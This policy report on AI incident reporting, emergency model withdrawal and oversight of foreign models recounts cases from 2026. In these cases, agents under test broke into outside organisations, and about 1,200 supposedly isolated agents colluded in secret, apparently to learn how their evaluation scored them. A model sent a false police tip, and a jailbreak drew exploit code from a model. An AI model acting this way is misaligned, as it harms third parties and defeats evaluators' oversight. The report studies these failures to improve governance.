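The three agencies published ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The last three cover reporting. According to a summary in National Law Review, a developer should:

- notify everyone whose systems its agent compromised, including those it only passed through on the way to its final target, and give their security staff timelines and transcripts;
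- make any reports that the law requires, and then voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA what the agent did without permission and why;
- tell the public where appropriate, ideally with an outside forensic audit.

The request to explain why the agent acted as it did matters most to other developers. A list of compromised computers helps their owners, but a developer with a different model needs to know whether the agent misread its instructions, found a gap in the test environment or learned during training that breaking rules was rewarded.

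*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, argues that the practices serve the laboratories and offer little to the companies that agents hit. This is partly unfair, since notifying victims is one of the ten practices. But the document does little to help a company that finds an intruder in its network and doesn't know that a developer's agent is responsible. The criticism is valid on this point, even though Mitiga sells products for such companies.

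### The Force's demand

On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, the coordinating body described earlier, responded to the visa applications by telling developers to disclose incidents immediately. Stan quotes its leaders' warning that "delayed notification" and inadequate corrective action would "not be tolerated". According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, the statement called reporting a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, but the report of the statement named no sanction or way of monitoring compliance.

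That doesn't create a legal duty, which would need a statute, a rule made under one, or a contract. The published accounts of the statement cite none of these. A week later, the three agencies still described reports to CAISSI and the NSA as voluntary.

The demand may still have some practical effect. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Scott Kupor, one of the Force's vice chairs, pointed to existing product-liability and corporate-responsibility laws, although legal experts quoted elsewhere doubt that such laws fit AI models well. On 3 December the Justice Department published guidance on how prosecutors should judge companies' AI compliance programmes. STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) notes that this creates no new offence. But if prosecutors already had a case against a developer under another law, a hidden incident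 could easily count against the developer.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official among the vice chairs, is designing the Force's reporting process. It should cover breaches, hacks and jailbreaks as well as control incidents, making it wider than the October practices. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists deadlines from a meeting on 3 December for signatories of the White House Accord, who are to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. None of the listed deadlines concerns incident reporting.

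### Hugging Face, July 2026

The first four dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, coverage in Fortune, and an independent investigation by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. The last entry comes from Fischer and Presta.

| Date | Stage | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Event | OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face |
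| 16 July | Disclosure by the victim | Hugging Face announced the attack |
| 20 July | Detection by the developer | OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them |
| 26 August | Independent report | METR published its findings, and OpenAI published its own report |
| October | Regulator's response | The EU's AI Office had judged OpenAI's disclosure to it insufficient and opened an investigation |

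Hugging Face, the victim, went public four days before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved. A 72-hour reporting deadline that started when OpenAI found out would not have shortened that delay. A report from Hugging Face to a body in contact with every developer might have, because each developer could have checked its running tests the same afternoon. A reporting channel for victims may therefore be faster than one for developers, though governments tend to think of reporting as something developers do.

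METR's report came 37 days after OpenAI's discovery, but its findings probably justified the delay. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' activity seemed aimed mainly at working out how the evaluation scored them. Hugging Face could not have learned this from its own logs. But METR could investigate only because OpenAI let it, and a company with more to hide might refuse.

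OpenAI's obligations in the EU are less clear. If the breach counts as a serious incident, OpenAI's first report was due by 25 July under the code's five-day limit. Fischer and Presta doubt that it meets the Act's definition, since it caused no death, disruption of critical infrastructure or other listed harm. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance isn't binding. The breach also happened before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August, which could complicate a fine.

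### Google, Anthropic and Irregular

In May 2026, Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test by Irregular, a security firm that tests models for developers. Google confirmed this in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Fischer and Presta say Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, while TechRadar reports a delay of roughly four months from the breach. Both could be right if Google learned of the breach in July.

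Anthropic had a similar problem with an outside evaluation. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. According to TechRadar, the models had been told they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with the evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet.

An early shared report could have warned Google only if somebody had noticed the first mistake in April or early May. One sentence would then have been enough ("check that your test machines are really offline"), and Google could have acted on it in an afternoon. If Anthropic found the problem only in July, even an instant report would have come too late for Google. A prompt report from Google would still have helped other developers, because the same kind of failure at two companies would have given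 them a good reason to search their old test records.

A firm that tests several developers' models is well placed to notice such a pattern, but its contracts may stop it from telling one client about another. Participants in a NIST workshop called for stronger contract terms on notifying others about incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Developers could start by letting their testers report a dangerous set-up to the lead agency without naming the client.

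Two other cases suggest that slow detection is a bigger problem than slow reporting. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic noticed 72 days later and told the police in early October. OpenAI took roughly 54 days to notice a breach of a Medicare statistics portal and about another month to tell Australia's government, which heard 84 days after the breach. A 72-hour reporting deadline, counted from discovery, would have brought the Australian report forward by about four weeks and the Philadelphia one by perhaps a few days. A security standard requiring developers to review every contact between a test agent and an outside system within a day could have saved much more time.

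### What a sound response looks like

From 2027, a US developer could be required or asked to report the same event to California, New York, Illinois, the EU's AI Office, CISA, CAISSI, the NSA and the Force, so one form should serve them all. CIRCIA's proposed rule would excuse some companies from reporting to CISA if they have already reported to another federal agency that shares information with it. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told Federal News Network that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements.

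If CISA became the lead agency, it would be the natural place to send the form, with CAISSI reading the technical parts. On its current form, CISA asks for details from a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, according to Mascellino. Those details are useful after a break-in, but a report on the visa applications would also need to include the agent's instructions, its permissions and the point at which it departed from them.

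A serious case could then run like this.

1. Within 24 hours of suspecting an incident, the developer sends half a page to a duty officer whose name and number it already has. The notice says which model was involved, what it seems to have done, whether it has stopped and who may be affected. Some of this will turn out to be wrong, and the developer shouldn't be punished for honest mistakes.
2. On the same day, the developer contacts the victims' security staff directly. In the Medicare case, OpenAI wrote to a general public inbox.
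3. The developer preserves the evidence before anyone repairs anything.
4. It updates the same form after 72 hours and then every two weeks, marking what has changed.
5. The lead agency appoints outside investigators and gives them a right to see the records, so that an inquiry doesn't depend on the developer's permission.
6. The agency publishes the causes and the lessons within about 90 days, leaving out anything that would help an attacker.

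Evidence needs care because a model may behave differently when investigators repeat the same test. The October practices recommend that developers keep the model weights, versions saved during training, network logs and records of actions that safeguards blocked. They also recommend that people verify the key facts and that models from a different family cross-check them. Using a different family is sensible because models from one company tend to make similar mistakes. Developers should settle any conflict with privacy rules before an incident, because some of these records may contain customers' data that the company would normally delete.

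Good records also help limit disruption. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that an organisation that can't tell how far an AI failure extends may suspend far more of its systems than it needs to. Before restarting, the developer can replay the incident to check that the new controls would have caught it.

### Protection from liability

A frank report explains what failed and when the company knew. Hoefer points out that this information is as valuable to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. The 2015 sharing law protects some exchanges of threat information, but it may not cover a developer's account of its own mistakes.

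Suppose that reporting an incident costs a developer *R* in fines and claims. If it stays silent, outsiders find out anyway with probability *q*, and it then pays *L* plus a penalty *P* for concealment. Reporting is cheaper when *R* < *q*(*L* + *P*), so the penalty has to exceed

*R*/*q* − *L*.

The table uses invented numbers, with *L* at $20 million.

| Cost of reporting | Penalty needed if the chance of discovery is 25% | Penalty needed if it is 40% |
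|---|---|---|
| $20 million, without protection | $60 million | $30 million |
| $8 million, with protection | $12 million | Almost none |

California's $1 million maximum is far below most of these figures. Protection reduces the penalty needed, but so does making discovery more likely through audits, victims' reports and whistleblowers. Making discovery more likely has the advantage of not reducing victims' compensation. If protection saves the developer $12 million, some of that may be money a victim would otherwise have received.

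In November the Force moved towards protecting companies from liability. *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, relays Bloomberg's report that officials urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report them. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes the relief as meant for companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed. The two reports differ on who would benefit. A hospital with reasonable security probably deserves leniency when a new kind of attack gets through, but the developer whose agent carried out the attack has a much weaker claim.

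Aviation is a better model. American pilots can report their own errors to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. After a crash, a separate safety board investigates. Courts can't use the board's report in a lawsuit for damages, but victims can still sue and prove the facts with other evidence.

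AI developers that promptly report near misses could similarly be protected from fines. When an incident has harmed someone, the developer's report could be kept out of court, but victims could still use the logs and call witnesses. A developer that hid an incident would get no protection. Victims may still struggle to win, because the main US hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorised access, and a developer whose agent acted unprompted can argue that nobody intended the access.

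### Silence and over-reporting in the data

According to TechRadar's article, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent actions between July and October 2026, and about half of them reached an outside party. The article also gives its author's own tally of over 80 incidents, which is hard to check. Near misses and harmless violations should greatly outnumber cases that affect outsiders, so the disclosures probably omit many of the milder cases. Either the developers didn't notice them or they chose not to publish them.

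An agency can look for unreported incidents in other ways. A developer that runs thousands of agents and reports nothing for a year is more likely to have poor monitoring than perfect control. It is also a bad sign if victims or journalists regularly find incidents first, or if several companies suddenly disclose old cases after one of them does. The agency should record how long a developer takes to detect an incident separately from how long it then takes to report it, because slow detection calls for better monitoring and slow reporting calls for stronger reporting rules.

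Organisations may over-report if the law punishes missed reports but not useless ones. US banks, which must report suspicious transactions, file millions of reports a year. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group with an interest in lighter rules, law enforcement followed up on a median of about 4% of reports. CIRCIA, the US law on reporting cyber incidents, could also lead to over-reporting, since CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations.

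Signs that reporting has become a formality would be a rising number of reports but a smaller share leading to a warning or a fix, many reports filed just before the deadline, and stock phrases in place of a specific cause. The agency could respond by raising the threshold for compulsory reports while keeping a short voluntary form for near misses. It should also tell each company what it did with the report, since companies that never hear back have little reason to write careful ones.

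## Withdrawing a model in an emergency and keeping services running

An incident report may describe a danger too urgent to wait for a fix. The developer or the government can switch the model off, but this also stops the services that depend on it. For example, if attackers are using a shared model to break into banks, withdrawing it will shut down any hospital assistants built on it.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a flaw in a model is expected to cost the public $10 million a day. Withdrawing the model would remove the whole risk but cost operators $30 million a day. Blocking only the function that attackers use would remove 90% of the risk and cost $1 million a day. Compared with doing nothing, blocking the function would save society $8 million a day, and withdrawing the model would lose it $20 million. Withdrawal is better than blocking only if expected losses exceed $290 million a day,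 because it costs $29 million a day more and removes only the remaining tenth of the risk.

| Measure | Who keeps the service | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one function | Everyone, without that function | The danger comes from a recognisable kind of request | Attackers reword the request, and the block stops some innocent ones |
| Limit access to vetted users | Approved organisations | Defenders need the dangerous ability | Vetting takes time, and small operators tend to come last |
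| Return to an earlier version | Everyone, with an older model | A new release or update caused the problem | The older version may have the same flaw |
| Suspend one region or group | Everyone else | The danger is confined to that group | The developer may be unable to tell who belongs to it |
| Withdraw the model | Nobody | Grave harm is likely and nothing narrower works | Every service that depends on the model stops at once |

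These measures work only on hosted models, since nobody can recall open weights.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

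| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm in Washington | The Commerce Department's order arrives, and Anthropic disables both models for all customers |
| 18 June | Members of Congress ask the department to explain its decision |
| 23 June | An American customer sues the government |
| 26 June | The department lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
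| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it blocked everyone from using both models. Its other models stayed available.

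The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the technique could make a cyber weapon work. He also said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix or pull the model and that the company had refused.

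Anthropic called the technique narrow and said officials had given it only verbal evidence. It later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if the result is right, withdrawing the model removed very little danger, because an attacker could have used another one.

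The way the dispute ended also suggests that a narrower measure would have been enough. Anthropic trained a filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The filter also interrupts more harmless programming work than before. DW (2026) reports that the department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks. If Anthropic refused to make such a fix before 12 June, the government had good reason to compel one, but the refusal still wouldn't justify cutting off every foreign user.

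### The legal basis

The Commerce Department relied on export controls, which govern the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. It sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. Just Security notes that the department had often sent such letters to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes their use to restrict access to a model as unprecedented.

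Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg had published. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in specific countries, including Russia and China. But the order covered foreigners of every nationality, and the letter didn't explain which military-intelligence use the models made possible. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

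It is also unclear whether letting someone use a hosted model exports anything. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the weights. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and treating an answer as a release of the model would be "a considerable stretch," according to the essay. The department could argue that distillation lets users copy a model through its answers. But software can also be reverse-engineered with effort, and the rules still don't count giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Letting an employee read the weights is a much clearer case of an export.

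Rozenshtein thought the order had a plausible legal framework, but he noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would hardly have been necessary if existing law clearly covered remote access.

### What operators lost

The customer that sued was Legion, a start-up that makes litigation technology, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The company is American, but Business Today (2026) reports that its developers work in Canada. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), it also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it described as integral to its platform.

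The public had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days, so probably not many operators had come to depend on it. Older Claude models were also still running. According to The State of AI, a website covering the industry, running sessions failed and new requests went to a weaker model, but this account is not well supported. The same order would have done far more damage if it had applied to a three-year-old model that hundreds of hospitals relied on.

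The reaction abroad was strong. Fortune (2026) describes foreign customers, including many of Europe's largest companies, as collateral damage in an American dispute. Nolan (2026) writes in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the order confirmed European fears of a US "kill switch". The partial restoration on 26 June helped only American organisations.

### The missing procedure

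Anthropic says it tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others. But the company and the government had no agreed way to judge a flaw found after launch. Hersman calls what followed a "pickup game", in which the two sides made up the rules as they went.

In their letter *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether other public models had the same capability, and whether the department had first asked for a fix and shown the developer its evidence. They also asked what would have to change before the department restored access, how long that would take, and who would decide. A government with a proper emergency procedure would have had answers to these questions before it sent the order.

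### The Pentagon and Anthropic's terms of use

The Pentagon had already used a different security power against Anthropic. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon wanted Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use another law to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply the model.

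Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military.

Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. On 27 August the California court found that the measures unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising the government and denied it a fair process beforehand. It also found that Anthropic didn't meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in the law Hegseth had invoked. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" AI model.

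On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in this case covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" how a product works. The majority held that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulation, even without a bad motive. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law doesn't cover a contractor that honestly and openly enforces restrictions, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

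The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in work for the department. The ruling doesn't ban Anthropic from the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to hear the case.

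The majority's reading is very broad, since all the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests. It also leaves developers facing conflicting demands. Within four months, one department penalised Anthropic for putting too many restrictions on its model, and another for safeguards it thought were too weak. A customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, as the California court said the Pentagon was free to do. If officials use security powers to win contract disputes, developers and foreign governments will have reason to doubt a genuine emergency order.

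When the Pentagon planned to stop using Claude, it gave itself 180 days to remove the products. The Commerce Department later showed less care toward other users.

### The EU's power to restrict a model

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model, or require its developer to reduce the risk. The Commission can require risk reduction only if it has evaluated the model and found serious, substantiated grounds for concern about a systemic risk. The AI Office can discuss the problem with the developer before the Commission takes any of these measures, and the Commission can make binding any commitments the developer offers.

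The Commission must give the developer written reasons and, normally, at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case it can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. This is much closer to a proper procedure than the June letter. An order also applies only to the EU market, so it needn't affect a hospital in Canada.

However, the Act protects the developer better than the operators. Article 93 does not exempt vital services or set an automatic end date for restrictions.

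### Limits on an emergency power

A law on emergency withdrawal should set its threshold by how much danger the flaw adds to what attackers can already do. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take the user beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn it into an attack?
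- How easily can someone find or obtain it?

This is a sensible start, but independent testers should do the scoring, because a developer benefits from a low score. The scale also leaves out how many services would stop. Withdrawing a model that 600 critical operators use should require stronger grounds than withdrawing one that few people use.

The Commerce Department's AI testing centre could gather evidence by repeating the reported attack on the model and several rivals within a day. If the rivals fail in the same way, withdrawing one model will do little good. The developer should get the results in writing, with any classified parts going only to staff who have clearance.

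Advance notice can be dangerous if it reveals a flaw that attackers hadn't found. But officials can warn the developer in confidence and tell critical operators to be ready to switch away from the model at a set time, without saying why. Even two hours' notice would let a hospital call in extra staff.

Exemptions for vital services are possible only if the developer can apply them. The June order was aimed at foreigners, but it affected everyone because Anthropic had no way to separate foreigners from other users. A lead agency should therefore require each developer of a designated model to show once a year that it can cut off a single function, customer, country or version. The agency should also agree in advance which services, such as ambulance dispatch, would keep a restricted form of the model. These services' accounts would need close monitoring, because attackers would try to take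 them over.

An order could lapse after seven days unless officials renew it with new evidence, and a judge with security clearance could review it within 72 hours. Ordinary lawsuits are too slow. Legion sued 11 days after the June order, and the controls ended a week later. The appeals court expedited the Pentagon case, but judgment still came 200 days after the petition, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

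These rules can slow the response to a fast-spreading attack, which is a good reason to let officials act first and justify themselves within days, but not to let an order run indefinitely. An agency is probably misusing the power if it restricts one company's model while leaving equally capable rivals alone, or keeps renewing an order without new evidence.

### Planning for a model to disappear

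An operator can't prevent a withdrawal, but it can limit the damage by preparing beforehand. Chizhik (2026), in *Frontier model offline by official order*, argues that a company's technical design determines whether it suffers an outage or switches smoothly.

The organisation first has to find every place where it uses the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, guidance from a law firm, recommends checking model names, aliases, routing rules and vendors' products as well as direct connections. A program set to use "the latest model" may have switched to a new one without anyone noticing. The firm also warns that a substitute model may need its own checks against data rules and promises to customers.

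The operator should then choose a fallback model and adapt its prompts, since prompts written for one model often work less well on another. A hospital could keep 200 old documents with known correct answers and run them through both models every month. It should use systems it controls to store its data, prompts and any examples used to adapt the model, in formats that other suppliers can read.

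Contracts can require a vendor to disclose which model and cloud host it uses, pass on withdrawal notices within an hour and help move the data. They can also reserve capacity on the fallback. But a contract can't oblige a developer to disobey a government order, so staff also need a manual procedure, with paper forms and a list of the work to do first. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires banks to keep exit plans for technology suppliers that support important functions, and hospitals could reasonably do the same for models.

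Exercises show whether these arrangements work. A hospital could switch off the model for one shift, with extra staff on hand, and count how many documents people process without it. It may find that the fallback account has expired, or that the only employee who knew the manual procedure has left. The June order arrived on a Friday evening, so the lead agency should also rehearse a withdrawal at that time with a developer, a cloud company and several operators.

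### An 18-day outage

In an invented example, a hospital group receives 4,000 documents a day, such as referrals and test results, and a model sorts and summarises them. Without the model, staff can process 1,600 a day, so the backlog grows by 2,400 a day and reaches 43,200 after 18 days. When the model returns, the group can process 1,000 documents a day beyond new arrivals, so clearing the backlog takes about 43 more days and the disruption lasts about two months in total.

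| Arrangement during the outage | Backlog after 18 days | Time to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 43,200 | 43 days |
| A fallback covers the whole shortfall from day 5 | 9,600 | 10 days |
| An overloaded fallback handles 1,000 documents a day | 25,200 | 25 days |

A fallback that works fully after four days is much better than one that starts immediately but handles less than half the shortfall, so the group may gain more from reserving enough capacity than from switching instantly.

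How long documents wait also depends on the order in which staff handle them. If staff take them in order of arrival, the longest wait is nearly 11 days, for a document that arrives about a week into the outage. If staff take urgent documents first, and 1,200 a day are urgent, they can handle those on the day they arrive, but routine documents will wait longer. The withdrawn model may have been used to identify the urgent documents, in which case senders could mark them instead.

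### Backups that fail too

A fallback helps only if it survives whatever stopped the main model.

| What happens | Older model from the same developer | Rival's model on the same cloud | Rival's model on another cloud | Own copy of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government bans one model | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| Government bans one developer | Fails | Works | Works | Works |
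| The cloud goes down | Fails if it runs there | Fails | Works | Works on the operator's own machines |
| Host state bars all foreign users | Fails for them | Fails if the rival is in the same country | Fails if the rival is in the same country | Keeps running |
| Attackers exploit a flaw common to many models | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail |

In June 2026 the first column was enough because the order named only two models, but the next order may be broader. Services that share a cloud can also fail together. In October 2025 a fault in Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted many otherwise unrelated services for much of a day.

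A popular fallback can also fail because everyone needs it at once. Suppose ten hospital groups each lose the capacity to process 2,400 documents a day, and all rely on the same backup supplier, which can process 10,000. It could fully serve any four of them, but if all ten switch at once, each gets only 1,000. Something like this may have happened on 4 June 2024, when ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity all had outages. Observers suspected that ChatGPT users switching to the other two had overloaded them, although nobody confirmed it.

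A hospital can't see this problem on its own because it knows only its own plan. The lead agency could ask every critical operator to name its fallback model, supplier and cloud. It could then add up the capacity they would all need on the same day and compare that with what each supplier has reserved.

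## Giving countries that depend on a foreign model a say in its security

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal version without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. It reached non-public files on 18 June, US time. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline that the Australian Computer Society's magazine *Information Age* built from documents tabled in parliament, shows that OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, about 12 weeks after the break-in.

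The website held statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The incident still tested how much a government can learn from a foreign developer and demand of it, even though no Australian service relied on the agent.

Australia caused some of the delay itself. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the site offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September, nine days after the email. A country with a legal right to prompt notice would therefore also need a staffed desk to receive it.

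Good relations between leaders didn't help much. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice of the breach. After the email arrived, ministers' staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. The agency's head of information security planned to "seek agreement" that OpenAI would publish nothing without Australia's consent.

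### What Australia could compel

A Senate inquiry asked Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to appear in Canberra on 1 October, but neither did. Stan (2026), in *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia's Senate inquiry on AI*, reports that both companies blamed the short notice and that Anthropic asked for another date. An Australian committee can summon people in Australia, but it has no practical way to make an executive in California attend.

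OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a different parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. He apologised and agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said staff chose that inbox because they had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical people to tell, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports.

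At the hearing, OpenAI also promised to notify victims before it fully understood an incident, and Kwon said it had told New South Wales about a newer breach within 48 hours. The Medicare notice had taken 29 days from the company's own record of the break-in, so publicity seems to have changed its behaviour. But this is the company's own policy, which it can drop. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that telling Australia about breaches was at their discretion, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, and said they would welcome a law.

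The breach also didn't lead to a penalty. HeadTopics reports that the federal police told parliament they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also says the agent broke no current law. The legal position is less certain than this suggests, because the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, didn't answer directly when a reporter asked him about it.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the recommendation on incident reporting is only to "consider" making it compulsory. Albanese went further and promised a regulator that could impose significant penalties, under a bill due in 2027. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), companies could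 be penalised for refusing independent checks of their models or for failing to report incidents quickly.

Australia can probably enforce a reporting duty against any developer that earns money there, but inspection is harder. According to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), a parliamentary committee wants evaluators with "employee-like access" to developers, and suggests that companies training abroad could comply through the international network of AI safety institutes. If the computers and staff are in California, that access requires the developer's consent and, in practice, the US government's tolerance.

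### SWIFT and its overseers

Banks have long had a similar problem with SWIFT, a company near Brussels whose network carries payment instructions between more than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries. Most of those countries have no authority over it, but central banks have overseen it jointly under a formal arrangement since 1998.

1. The National Bank of Belgium leads, because SWIFT has its headquarters there. It has an agreement with SWIFT about access to information and separate agreements with the other central banks.
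2. Its staff follow SWIFT from day to day. They read internal audit reports and reviews of incidents, and question the managers responsible.
3. Specialists from the Group of Ten central banks, which include those of the United States, Japan and Britain, examine the technical findings with the Belgians.
4. Senior officials from the same central banks agree on what SWIFT should improve. The National Bank of Belgium passes on their recommendations and checks what SWIFT does about them.
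5. A wider forum, created in 2012, tells other central banks, such as those of Australia, China and India, about the conclusions and lets them comment on priorities.

The overseers have traditionally relied on persuasion instead of fines. This is stronger than it sounds because banks own SWIFT and fill its board, and the central banks supervise many of those banks at home or at least deal with them daily, so a SWIFT director who ignored the overseers would soon have to explain why to their own bank's regulator.

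The largest test came in February 2016, when thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and used its SWIFT connection to send the Federal Reserve Bank of New York false instructions to transfer nearly $1 billion. The New York Fed transferred about $101 million, and $81 million of it disappeared in the Philippines. SWIFT's own network worked as intended, but a weakness at one customer endangered the others, because banks assume SWIFT messages are genuine and act on them.

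SWIFT responded with a set of security rules for its customers. The first version had 16 compulsory controls, such as separating the SWIFT computers from the rest of the office network, and 11 optional ones. Each customer had to declare whether it complied. Other banks could ask to see the declaration before doing business with that customer, and SWIFT could report laggards to their national supervisors. SWIFT later required an independent assessment to support each declaration.

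SWIFT reported that customers accounting for 89% of its membership and 99% of its message traffic had filed their declarations by the first deadline, at the end of 2017. That is impressive for a company with no power to fine anyone, but a declaration doesn't prove that a customer is secure. The evidence that the controls reduced theft is weaker. SWIFT reported in 2019 that the typical fraudulent transfer had fallen from over $10 million to between $250,000 and $2 million. Better controls may explain this, or thieves may have learned that smaller sums attract less attention. Thefts through SWIFT connections continued, including one of about $10 million from Banco de Chile in 2018.

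Joint oversight has also done little for members in conflict with a powerful state. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT payment records held in the United States. Some of the overseers knew but considered the matter outside their remit, and the public learned of it from newspapers in 2006. Russia's central bank had a seat in the wider forum, but SWIFT still disconnected seven Russian banks when the EU ordered it to in March 2022. A dependent state can get better security from an arrangement like this, but shouldn't expect it to guarantee continued access.

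### The EU's financial resilience act

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025, also covers suppliers that have outside shareholders and are often headquartered abroad. It exerts control over these suppliers through the financial firms that buy from them.

1. Each financial firm gives its national authority a register of its technology contracts, including the subcontractors behind important functions.
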